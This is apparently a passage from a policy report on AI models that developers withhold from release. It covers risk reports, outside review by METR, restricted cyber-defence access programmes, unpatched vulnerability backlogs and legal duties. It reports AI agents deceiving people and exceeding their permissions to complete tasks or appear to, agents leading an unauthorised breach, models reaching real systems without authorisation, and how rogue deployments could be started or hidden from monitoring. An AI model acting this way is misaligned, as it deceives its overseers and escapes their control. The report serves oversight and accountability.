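The main argument for withholding is that outsiders misuse the models they can get, and this danger is also well documented. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. Every case involved Claude Haiku, Sonnet or Opus, the company's less capable model families. The report argues that AI adds most to the danger by helping attackers at every stage of an operation, so they can work faster and attack more targets with fewer resources. No case involved a Mythos-class model, as one would expect if restricting those models had worked. This is only modest evidence, because Anthropic published a selection of cases and can see only how people use its own models.

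Withholding a capability also gains less time if others can soon build it. OpenAI expects that many models outside the company, including open ones, will soon have abilities comparable to those of its July agents. A few months may still help a defender who has software to repair, but they won't help much if nobody tells the defender what is coming.

Anthropic is therefore right that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and the July breach demonstrates this almost directly. Anthropic also benefits from this claim, since it makes its money by selling models and the claim weakens the case for withholding future ones. But this does not mean that release is safer. If OpenAI had sold its July prototype with the same safeguards turned off, criminals could have aimed it at targets of their choice, and it could still have misbehaved on its own.

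The more important comparison is between a model with proper monitoring and containment and one without them. In July, many of these protections were in place for OpenAI's customers but not for its researchers' tests. A company that keeps a model internal needs them from the start of training. OpenAI's agents left their first messages in May, while the model that later led the attack was still in development.

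## Can outsiders check an assessment they cannot read in full?

Outsiders cannot test a model that its developer keeps internal, so they depend largely on what the developer writes about it. Anthropic's main document of this kind is its risk report, a periodic assessment of whether its models could contribute to a catastrophe. The company removes some passages from the public version and sends fuller versions to selected reviewers. Public readers therefore have to judge both Anthropic's argument and whether the missing text would weaken it.

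### What a risk report contains

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February, the first under its current policy, covered four dangers: sabotage by AI models, automated research, the use of AI to make known chemical and biological weapons, and its use to make novel ones. For each danger, Anthropic described how the harm could come about, what its models could do, which safeguards it had and how much risk remained. Unlike a system card, which covers one model at release, the report covered the whole company, including models that only its staff used. Anthropic rated the risk from novel weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty, and the other three risks as very low.

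Anthropic assesses each risk in two ways. It considers how much risk its models add to what other developers' models already pose, and how much risk there would be if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. The second test is harder to pass, because a company cannot lower the assessed risk by pointing to careless rivals.

Anthropic also has to explain why the benefits justify the remaining risk. In February it argued that continuing to develop AI was worthwhile because this kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. Outsiders can dispute that argument without seeing secret evidence, because it concerns what good a company like Anthropic can do.

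Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is more systematic about misalignment. Its case rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is very unlikely. Separating the claims helps a reviewer, who can accept one and reject another. Anthropic also included a review of the misalignment section by Claude, but Claude is Anthropic's own model, so this is not an outside check.

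*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary from a cybersecurity blog, puts the August report at 186 pages, so few people will check all of it. Parts of the report are candid about problems that outsiders could hardly have discovered for themselves. thezvi lists among its topics an instance of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, and a production training run that directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour.

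### Deadlines and redactions

Anthropic must publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report has a coverage date, up to 30 days before publication, and covers every model in public use on that date. It must cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in an earlier report. A model that does large-scale, fully autonomous research always qualifies. Anthropic may also include others.

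If Anthropic determines between reports that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of these kinds, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start at that determination, even if staff began using the model earlier, and the policy sets no deadline for making the determination. Anthropic does not have to include an internal model in any report if it considers the model about as risky as its predecessors.

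Maheshwari and colleagues propose an earlier trigger in their IAPS template for reports on internal use. A developer would write a report whenever it internally deploys a substantially more capable or riskier model, arguing that the model is safe to deploy. A substantial increase in capability is enough to require a report, so a company could not skip it by deciding that the model was safe. People may still disagree about what counts as "substantially", but outsiders can dispute a claim about capability more easily than one about risk.

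The template also lists key indicators to report for each combination of threat and risk factor. It is meant to satisfy laws in California, New York and the European Union with one document. A fixed list makes omissions visible and would let a regulator compare companies. Anthropic's longer format gives more room for reasoning, which matters when no single test settles the question, but it makes a missing result harder to spot. A report could combine the two by putting the list first and the argument after it.

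Anthropic's policy lists legal obligations, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy as reasons for redacting text, but adds that its reasons are not limited to these. The company must disclose that each redaction exists and aims to justify it briefly, though it admits the justification will often be very general. The contents list of the February report shows one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]".

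Intellectual property is the most troublesome of these grounds. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that evaluators and companies have clashed because information a company regards as crucial intellectual property can also be relevant to a model's risks. For example, details of how a model was trained could let a rival copy the method, but a reviewer needs them to know whether the training rewarded deception.

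Some people can still read the redacted passages. At least 200 Anthropic employees must receive the complete report, and they can object if they think the public version is misleading. Until July 2026, Anthropic promised the complete report to all staff with regular clearance. It said it narrowed access because some information was too sensitive to share so widely in a growing company. Maheshwari and colleagues propose sending the most sensitive indicators, those about insider threats, confidentially to regulators, who may have a power to act on what they read that employees mostly lack.

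### When outside review is compulsory

Anthropic must commission an outside review when a risk report is "significantly redacted" and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one past the threshold for automated research. A report is significantly redacted if someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with its conclusions. Any one of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust can make that finding. The trust can also request a review at any other time, but that review may stay private.

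The reviewer then receives a version with only the redactions that the law requires or that protect Anthropic's legal rights. Anthropic asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days on the quality of the reasoning, any disagreements, whether the redactions are reasonable, and whether the missing material affects any of those disagreements. Reviewers must not disclose confidential details but can otherwise criticise the company freely. They must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the trust must approve their selection.

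These are good terms, but they become compulsory too late. Anthropic has to follow them only after it has itself concluded that a model has crossed the threshold. If it wrongly concludes that no model has, the rule does not require it to invite the reviewer who might correct the mistake.

Anthropic and its reviewers may already see the threshold differently. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further, writing in a comment quoted by thezvi that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold, one of the two ways for a model to count as highly capable, appeared to have been crossed. Anthropic has invited reviewers before being obliged to, so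 the weakness in the rule has not yet kept METR out, though it would matter if Anthropic became less willing.

### METR's pilot at four companies

METR examined four companies together in early 2026, testing their models as well as reading what the companies had written. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited chains of thought. They also supplied non-public information about what these models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR wrote a private report for each company and published a single report in May, after the companies decided which of their non-public details it could disclose.

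METR examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start and sustain a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents works on its own without anyone knowing about it or allowing it. It sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes agents' means using results from six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. When progress was easy to check, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an adversary. On motive, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to complete the work or appear to have completed it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

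METR concluded that internal AI agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment, but could not hide a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or keep one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face that July is consistent with this, although it involved a later model and the agents began inside tests that OpenAI had started. OpenAI stopped them once it understood what was happening. But METR's reassurance depended on a company investigating, and OpenAI did not investigate for weeks because its staff had missed the importance of the early warning signs.

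The pilot's design suits withheld capabilities well. METR assessed companies rather than products, so the pilot could cover models that were never released. The companies also had no right to approve the final report, though they received a draft a week before publication and METR made minor changes in response.

METR acknowledged that a company could withdraw from the pilot without the public finding out, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth withdrew after seeing its private report. Companies could also remove or anonymise details about themselves, and some interesting supporting details were left out as a result. METR noted these changes publicly only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk.

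METR also needs companies to keep working with it. It acknowledged that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant. Any careful author might do the same, but METR has an extra reason to because it depends on the companies' goodwill.

METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which was a greater loss to readers. Anthropic's promises to match careful competitors apply only if it has strong evidence about those competitors' safeguards. METR had just looked inside four leading developers, so it was unusually well placed to provide some. But naming the weakest company might have ended the project, which METR hoped to repeat in late 2026.

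### Reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic's own assessments began with a pilot. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's deployed models very low but not fully negligible in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, which Anthropic published alongside an internal review and one by METR. Anthropic gave METR both the redacted and unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), so METR could compare what the public would see with the full text.

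The August 2026 report was a bigger test. In it, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment low. The models covered included Model 2, Anthropic's internal research model. METR gave its view on 20 October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

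This agreement offers limited reassurance because a safety argument based on limited ability weakens with every stronger model. By the time the review appeared, 97 days after the report's coverage date, Anthropic had finished training at least one stronger model. Good evidence about alignment or safeguards might have carried over to the next model, but METR found those parts of the case less convincing.

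Jurkovic and colleagues also reported that examples missing from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have thought too highly of the monitoring. The redactions may still have been justified, since details of weak monitoring could help an attacker. But without an outside reviewer, the public would not have known that the missing examples made the monitoring look worse.

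For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal report and described the exercise as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have redacted or vetoed the review. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit in this case for letting such a critical review appear, but the public might never hear of a review that a company had vetoed.

Anthropic had announced better terms five days earlier, too late for this review. According to NDTV, six METR researchers now have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may say publicly whether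 it thinks those redactions were justified.

METR is the only evaluator with this access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that is reviewing the August report's chapter on chemical and biological weapons, still needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Reuters reported earlier that week that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that OpenAI has promised to bring evaluators inside the company too.

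The November review of automated research shows that giving a reviewer better access does not necessarily mean the public learns more. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from what METR published, though METR could say whether its findings depended on the missing material. Because of such redactions, readers got METR's estimate of how much AI was speeding up research without many of the reasons behind it, so they have to decide how far to trust METR because they cannot check its reasoning themselves.

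### What a reviewer can establish

How much a reviewer can find out depends on access, roughly as follows.

| Question | Public version | Unredacted report | Employee-level access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence presented support the conclusion? | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Are the redactions fair? | No | Mostly | Yes |
| Did the company leave out unfavourable tests? | No | Rarely | Sometimes |
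| Does it have a model that it has not mentioned? | No | No | Probably, unless few staff know of it |
| Has something gone wrong that the company has not noticed? | No | No | Sometimes |

Careful outside review can improve an assessment as well as grade it. In May 2026, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the February argument that the risk from automated research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion, but this criticism of the argument did not mean that the risk was high. METR (2026) published both an original and an updated version of its review, and expected Anthropic to revise the public report too.

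Reviewers cannot learn from a report what its authors do not know. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them in July. The search missed a batch of transcripts containing the fourth case, which dated from January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Staff came across that batch in August while assembling material for METR.

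According to METR (2026), Anthropic shared an unredacted version of its sabotage report on Opus 4.6 for METR's review in March. Even that version could not have mentioned the January case, because Anthropic had not found it. The February risk report did not mention the eleven-month gap in Anthropic's biological weapons classifiers for the same reason, so an unredacted version would not have revealed it either.

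Preparing for outside review can also reveal problems. Anthropic found the fourth case because it had to gather records for METR, before METR had drawn any conclusions from them. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude examine the 9.2 million that looked most relevant, and found no other case as serious.

Undisclosed models and withheld tests pose a different problem, because the company knows about them. A reviewer who works from a report can ask whether it covers every important model but has to take the answer on trust. Researchers with employee-level access can question staff and search internal tools. Hiding a large model from them would require many people to keep quiet, but it would be much easier to hide an awkward test that a small team ran once and abandoned.

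Few people are available to do this work. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that METR's founder and head, Beth Barnes, has struggled to hire enough researchers. The companies also choose their reviewers. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) says that Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's access but not its authority, because a bank cannot choose or refuse its examiners, while an AI company can do both unless a law or contract prevents it. Safe Superintelligence, which has never released a model, was not among the four companies in METR's pilot.

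## Who gets access to a withheld capability, and what happens to what it finds?

Restricted release lets selected outsiders use a withheld model, which goes further than letting reviewers evaluate it. The two largest programmes concern cybersecurity. Anthropic started Project Glasswing in April 2026 so that chosen organisations could search software for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to sell to everyone. OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber two months earlier to give security practitioners versions of its models that refuse fewer requests.

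### Selection, checks and withdrawal

Anthropic picked Glasswing's members itself, mainly by how much harm an attack on their software could do. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), for most of the partners that joined in June, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each partner also had to meet security requirements. OpenAI instead takes applications and admits applicants who pass its checks. For individuals, these include verifying a government identity document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. Since 1 September, individual members have also needed a passkey stored on a physical device, which is much harder to steal than a password. Those without one drop back to the ordinary level of access.

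An identity check does not establish what someone intends, so OpenAI also limits what each member can do. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. Suppose an engineer asks for a working attack on a flaw that is already public, to test whether a repair holds. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines. For a verified defender, GPT-5.5 writes the attack and a vulnerable test server to try it on, but won't run the attack against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which requires stronger verification, will run it against a live website. Such a request does not show whether the engineer has permission to attack that website. OpenAI acknowledged that wider access would depend on better ways to confirm which systems people are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

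Both companies therefore want records of what members do. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that the company might restrict customers who do not let it retain their data, or who reach its models through another company's platform. Anthropic deletes retained data after 30 days unless its automated systems have flagged it or the law requires otherwise. These records can expose a partner who uses the model to attack strangers, but they are much less useful against one who finds a flaw during permitted work and exploits it later without the model. They also contain the flaws partners have found, which gives thieves another reason to break into the companies' systems.

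A developer can quickly stop a partner from running new searches, but the partner keeps everything it has already found. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar everyone who was not a US national from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the company cut off all users the same day. It began readmitting some American organisations to Mythos two weeks later.

### How the two programmes grew

| 2026 | Project Glasswing | OpenAI's programmes |
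|---|---|---|
| February | | Pilot of Trusted Access for Cyber |
| April | About 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation | Expansion to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams; vetted government bodies at every level |
| May–June | About 150 more organisations, in over 15 countries | Deutsche Telekom, the Spanish bank BBVA and dozens of other European organisations |
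| September | | Thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces; an offer to Ukraine's government |

Most of Glasswing's first partners were large technology companies. The June expansion added suppliers of power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) lists its first named members, which were also mostly large organisations, including banks such as Citi and Goldman Sachs and security companies such as CrowdStrike. OpenAI's September total, from its *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), covers Daybreak, its broader cyber defence programme. By November, OpenAI was also supplying NATO's core institutions.

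These numbers count access to different things, so they don't show that OpenAI was far more open. Glasswing's partners all had Anthropic's strongest model, Mythos Preview, which was the first to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks. Most of OpenAI's members had a general model with fewer refusals, and OpenAI did not expect even GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much better at hacking than ordinary GPT-5.5. Once OpenAI had a model it considered critically dangerous, GPT-6 Astra, it also limited the strongest abilities to trusted testers at first.

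Anthropic has moved towards OpenAI's approach. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) began offering qualifying security professionals three levels of access, covering Mythos 5.1 as well as less restricted models. Anthropic had said in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. By then it had admitted about 200 organisations to Glasswing, and selecting the rest individually would have been impractical.

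### Refusals, an exception and an intrusion

Hours after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell, called in financial executives to warn them about it. Several large American banks then began testing the model at their urging. European banks without access had to wait, and the French developer Mistral started work on its own model in response. According to Ziyauddin, in *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Programme*, a European Commission spokesperson said in May that OpenAI had offered the Commission open access to cybersecurity features and that Anthropic had been less forthcoming. But Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, praised Anthropic for limiting access.

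Anthropic refused at least one request outright. The New York Times reported in May that a member of a Chinese think tank had asked at a conference in Singapore that Beijing be given access to Mythos. American officials were almost certain that the Chinese government had approved the request. China's embassy in Washington said it was not familiar with the request and denied any link to the government.

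The US National Security Agency (NSA), on the other hand, was using Mythos by April, according to Axios, even though its parent, the Defense Department, had blacklisted Anthropic. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI To Extend Cyber Program to Government Agencies* reports that the Trump administration had labelled the company a "supply chain risk" in March, after it refused to give the military unrestricted use of its models. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so a rule that reserves a model for defenders is hard to apply to it. Anthropic could reasonably trust its own government more than China's, but that is a judgment about whose side an organisation is on, not whether its work is defensive.

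Bloomberg News reported that a few members of a private Discord channel gained unauthorized access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it. They reportedly used details from a data breach at Mercor, which supplies contractors to AI developers. Careful selection of partners does little to prevent this kind of intrusion, and every new partner adds accounts that somebody could steal. If each partner had a hypothetical, independent 1 percent chance per year of leaking access, the chance of at least one leak in a year would be 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 percent, with 50 partners and 87 percent with 200. A holder therefore cannot keep expanding a restricted release and still count on keeping attackers out.

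### Thousands of flaws, few repairs

By 22 May, Glasswing's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which protects and speeds up websites, found 400 of them. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before.

At first, partners had to keep these discoveries confidential, so they could not freely warn others at risk. Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* reports that Anthropic dropped the rule after critics said it could leave smaller organisations exposed. The new terms, which ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* also describes, let partners share what they find if they follow responsible disclosure practices. The usual practice is to tell the software's maker privately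 and wait about 90 days before publishing.

Anthropic's May update gave no total for how many of the partners' flaws had been fixed. The best public figures on repairs come from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Anyone can read and reuse open-source code, and volunteers maintain much of it.

In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026), who works at the security company VulnCheck, compared Anthropic's claims about this scan with the company's public ledger. In September, he calculated that 9.8 percent of 26,153 findings had reached a maintainer and 0.8 percent had been fixed. These percentages cover only Anthropic's open-source findings, though news reports often set them beside the partners' 10,000 flaws. They also depend on which Anthropic record is used. The ledger listed 202 repairs, while the company's dashboard showed 421,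 or 1.6 percent.

| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Fixed | Fixed, as a share of those found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 | 0.4% |
| September | 26,153 | About 2,550 | 202 or 421 | 0.8% or 1.6% |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 | 1.7% |

The latest figures come from Anthropic's dashboard (2026), which covers findings by Mythos and other Claude models. Anthropic doubled the number of reports between September and November, but the share of findings with a fix barely changed.

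Those shares make the situation look worse than it is, because some of the findings are mistakes. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 findings by November and confirmed 94 percent as real. The reviewed findings were probably not a random sample, as Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) points out about an earlier batch, so the rest may be less reliable. Claude also overrates severity. Among flaws that both Claude and a maintainer rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two categories and maintainers put 51.3 percent there. Claude rated one flaw in Temporal Server critical, but the maintainers scored it 2.3 out of 10 because an attacker would already need a privileged internal credential. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, received five reports, which yielded one real vulnerability.

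Even so, maintainers had fixed only about one in eight of the 5,087 flaws reported to them by November. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of those reports directly, without an independent check, so some may be false alarms. For the other 1,862, a security firm first reproduced the flaw, judged how serious it was and wrote a report. If a flaw is real, the maintainer has to design a repair that doesn't break anything else, test it and release it, and then every user has to install it. Mythos made the search for flaws much faster but left most of this work to people. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up.

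Help Net Security's *What the AI patch gap means for enterprise security* (2026) reports estimates by the security company Tuskira from the first nine weeks of reports. About 25 verified flaws arrived per day, and maintainers visibly repaired about one and a half. Maintainers usually acknowledged a report within hours, but it took an estimated three to five months to get from a private report to an installed repair.

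Companies that repair their own code can move faster. In three weeks, customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Opus 4.7, a model on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Those flaws may have been easier to fix, but the customers also had paid engineers and did not need to persuade a volunteer to do the work. This suggests that, at this point, paying people to repair the flaws already found will help more than giving more organisations a model to search with.

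Both companies have begun to change their support accordingly. *Anthropic Gives Open Source Maintainers a Fast Track to Mythos Vulnerability Findings* (Gooding, 2026) describes Anthropic's free OSS Scanner, which sends reports with proposed fixes to projects that sign up. No person checks the reports first, so they don't have to wait in the security firms' queue, but maintainers have to weed out any false alarms. OpenAI's Patch the Planet works with researchers and maintainers to fix the flaws found. ITPro reports that more than 30 projects had joined it by June, including curl and Python.

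### Why a list of unfixed flaws is dangerous

A list of unfixed flaws is itself a withheld capability, since a thief who had it would hardly need Mythos. The list would also be easier to steal than the model. Industry estimates reported by the Financial Times put Mythos at about 8 trillion parameters, so its weights would take up terabytes, while tens of thousands of bug reports would fit on a memory stick. Parts of the list exist in more places too, since six outside firms review the findings and maintainers hold the reports about their own projects.

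Anthropic's ledger lets the company prove that it knows about a flaw without revealing the details. For each flaw that it has reported or plans to report, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters calculated from those details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but changing the details would produce a different hash. Once Anthropic publishes the flaw, outsiders can check that its description matches the earlier entry. A match does not show that the ledger is complete. In November it had 7,349 entries, about a fifth of the number of findings. The dates come from Anthropic's own records.

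Secrecy protects users only until somebody else finds the same flaw. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims Mythos has found over ten thousand major security vulnerabilities* cites an academic paper in which public models, including GPT-5.5, rediscovered under controlled conditions some of the flaws attributed to Mythos. Garrity found that 18 of the flaws Anthropic reported had already been patched, but an attacker who found such a flaw first would not announce it.

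Attackers have also become faster. According to Help Net Security's *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (2026), the security company Mandiant found that they took an average of 7 days to exploit a vulnerability in 2025, down from 63 in 2018. Once a flaw is known, a repair that takes three to five months to reach users may therefore come too late.

UC Today's *Cyber Apocalypse Overblown?* reports a VulnCheck study that found attackers rarely exploit flaws discovered by AI. Many of these flaws may be hard to exploit or not worth the effort. But most of the flaws on Anthropic's list have never been public, so their record so far is weak evidence of what would happen if the list leaked.

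The backlog also makes the usual deadline harder to keep. Publishing a flaw after 90 days pressures the maintainer to fix it, but helps attackers if there is still no fix. Garrity noted in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that ten of Anthropic's undisclosed findings had passed its stated deadline by June. He criticized the policy for having so many extensions and exceptions that its practical meaning was unclear. The US government has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose flaws or keep them secret, whereas Anthropic applies a policy it wrote itself.

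### Should defenders go first?

The argument for giving defenders a head start is that once they permanently repair a flaw, attackers can no longer use it. If defenders get the model first, they can repair flaws before attackers have a comparable tool.

That head start may be short. On 2 June, Anthropic predicted that many other companies would have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without adequate safeguards. One company may already have done so. ThreatCluster's *Darkreading Claude Mythos Unleashes Vulnerability Discovery Bottleneck*, an automated news summary and so a weak source, says that US government testers evaluated GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The summary says that GLM-5.3 builds exploits about as well as Mythos Preview and that attackers could bypass its defences in 64 to 100 percent of cases.

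Open-source maintainers have so far been able to use little of the head start. The dashboard's count of repairs rose by about 100 a month between September and November, and 4,458 reported flaws still had no known fix. At that rate, clearing them would take more than three years. The actual time is probably shorter, because many of the reports were new, some were false alarms and maintainers sometimes fix flaws without announcing it. But even five times the rate would mean nearly nine months of work. Early access has worked much better for organisations such as Mozilla, which can repair their own products.

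One objection is that a private company should not decide who gets protected first, as Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, told CNN (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). OpenAI had also written that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". Yet OpenAI still writes the criteria, checks the applicants and keeps its most permissive models for a smaller group. One advantage of its approach is that applicants who know the criteria can argue that they meet them, but OpenAI still decides who gets access. For the most dangerous abilities, it is hard to see how any company could avoid making that decision without handing it to a government.

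In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier made a different complaint about private control. He objected that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details. Anthropic had a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, but less reason to publish totals that did not match, a problem Garrity later found. Consistent monthly counts of flaws found, reported and fixed, including the partners' counts, would answer much of this criticism without helping attackers.

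Another objection is that early access favours large companies. Anthropic replies that these companies' repairs protect everyone who uses the same software. That is convincing for a browser such as Firefox, which millions of people can update, but less so for a small waterworks with old, customised control software and nobody to maintain it. OpenAI responded in September by promising $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical help, which it hoped defenders would use within six months. Water utilities, community banks and local governments are among those with priority. OpenAI sets the price of its own product, so the commitment may cost it much less than $1 billion, and it could win customers this way. Still, the training addresses a need that access alone does not. Even among organisations with 5,000 or more employees, nearly half of the security teams ProjectDiscovery surveyed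 closed or postponed findings without fully checking them, because they lacked time.

Unequal access between countries is harder to fix. A repair to shared software helps users in China and Europe as much as those in the United States, but each country also has banks, hospitals and ministries that run their own code. Their access to a withheld model can depend on the US government as well as the company, as foreign users discovered in June. This gives governments and companies abroad a reason to build similar models, as Mistral set out to do. Each new developer would choose its own safeguards, and defenders everywhere would have less time before attackers obtained a comparable model.

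## What does existing law require of a model that is never released?

A developer still has some legal duties for a model it never releases. The main ones come from the European Union's AI Act, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. For frontier models, these laws mostly require developers to assess catastrophic risks, explain how they manage them and report serious accidents. None of them requires a company to get permission before training a powerful model or letting its own staff use it. No US federal statute imposes similar duties, though several bills before Congress would.

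### The EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes a model from an AI system, which is a model plus what people need to use it, such as an interface and tools. Duties begin when a company first supplies a model or system in the EU ("places on the market") or when it "puts into service" a system. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's "own use", which Kwon and Casper read as covering internal deployment. If Halden, the invented maker of the waterworks model, set up a coding assistant for its engineers in Dublin, it would be putting a system into service without selling anything. If only its Californian staff used the assistant, Halden probably would not be putting it into service under the Act, because the use has to be in the EU.

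However, the rules for frontier developers apply to general-purpose models, and the Act's main text refers only to placing those models on the market. Under Recital 97, part of the preamble that helps courts interpret the Act, a model also counts as placed on the market when a company builds its own model into a system and puts that system into service. Staff seldom use a model alone because they need it connected to code and tools, so Kwon and Casper conclude that the rules cover most internal models in real use.

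Under the same recital, models are exempt if they are used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights, but models with "systemic risk" should always be subject to the relevant rules. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. Frontier models therefore seem to be covered even when they are used only internally. However, a recital cannot create a duty by itself, and in January 2026 Kwon and Casper described the boundaries as untested.

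The Act also has two exemptions for research. One covers research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. The other covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. If Halden builds a system to run experiments on why models deceive their testers, the second exemption should apply. Kwon and Casper think that speeding up commercial development is product-oriented work, so the exemption probably no longer applies if an engineer then has the system repair the training code for Halden's next commercial model. It is less clear whether the exemption applies if the system only runs its experiments but engineers use the findings to improve the product. Almost any safety experiment at an AI company might improve something it sells, so a strict reading would exempt very little.

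The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Its signatories agree to assess systemic risks over a model's whole lifecycle, including development, though they define their own risk tiers and decide what risk is acceptable. They give regulators a Safety and Security Framework describing their procedures in general terms. They must submit a detailed Model Report, with test results, only when they place a model on the market. Kwon and Casper therefore expect European regulators to learn about a company's policy for an internal model and any serious incidents, but not about the model's capabilities.

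This expectation is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97. If building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, doing so should also require a Model Report. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, could test this reading by asking a developer for one.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, explicitly refers to internal use. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. But its duties about internal use apply only to "large" developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Safe Superintelligence has nothing on sale, so it presumably falls below that threshold however capable its models are. It would have to report certain accidents to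 the state, but not how it manages the risks of using its own models.

SB 53 defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Sharing Halden's model with thirty waterworks would count as deployment and require a public transparency report. Letting METR test the model or letting Halden's whole staff use it would not count as deployment.

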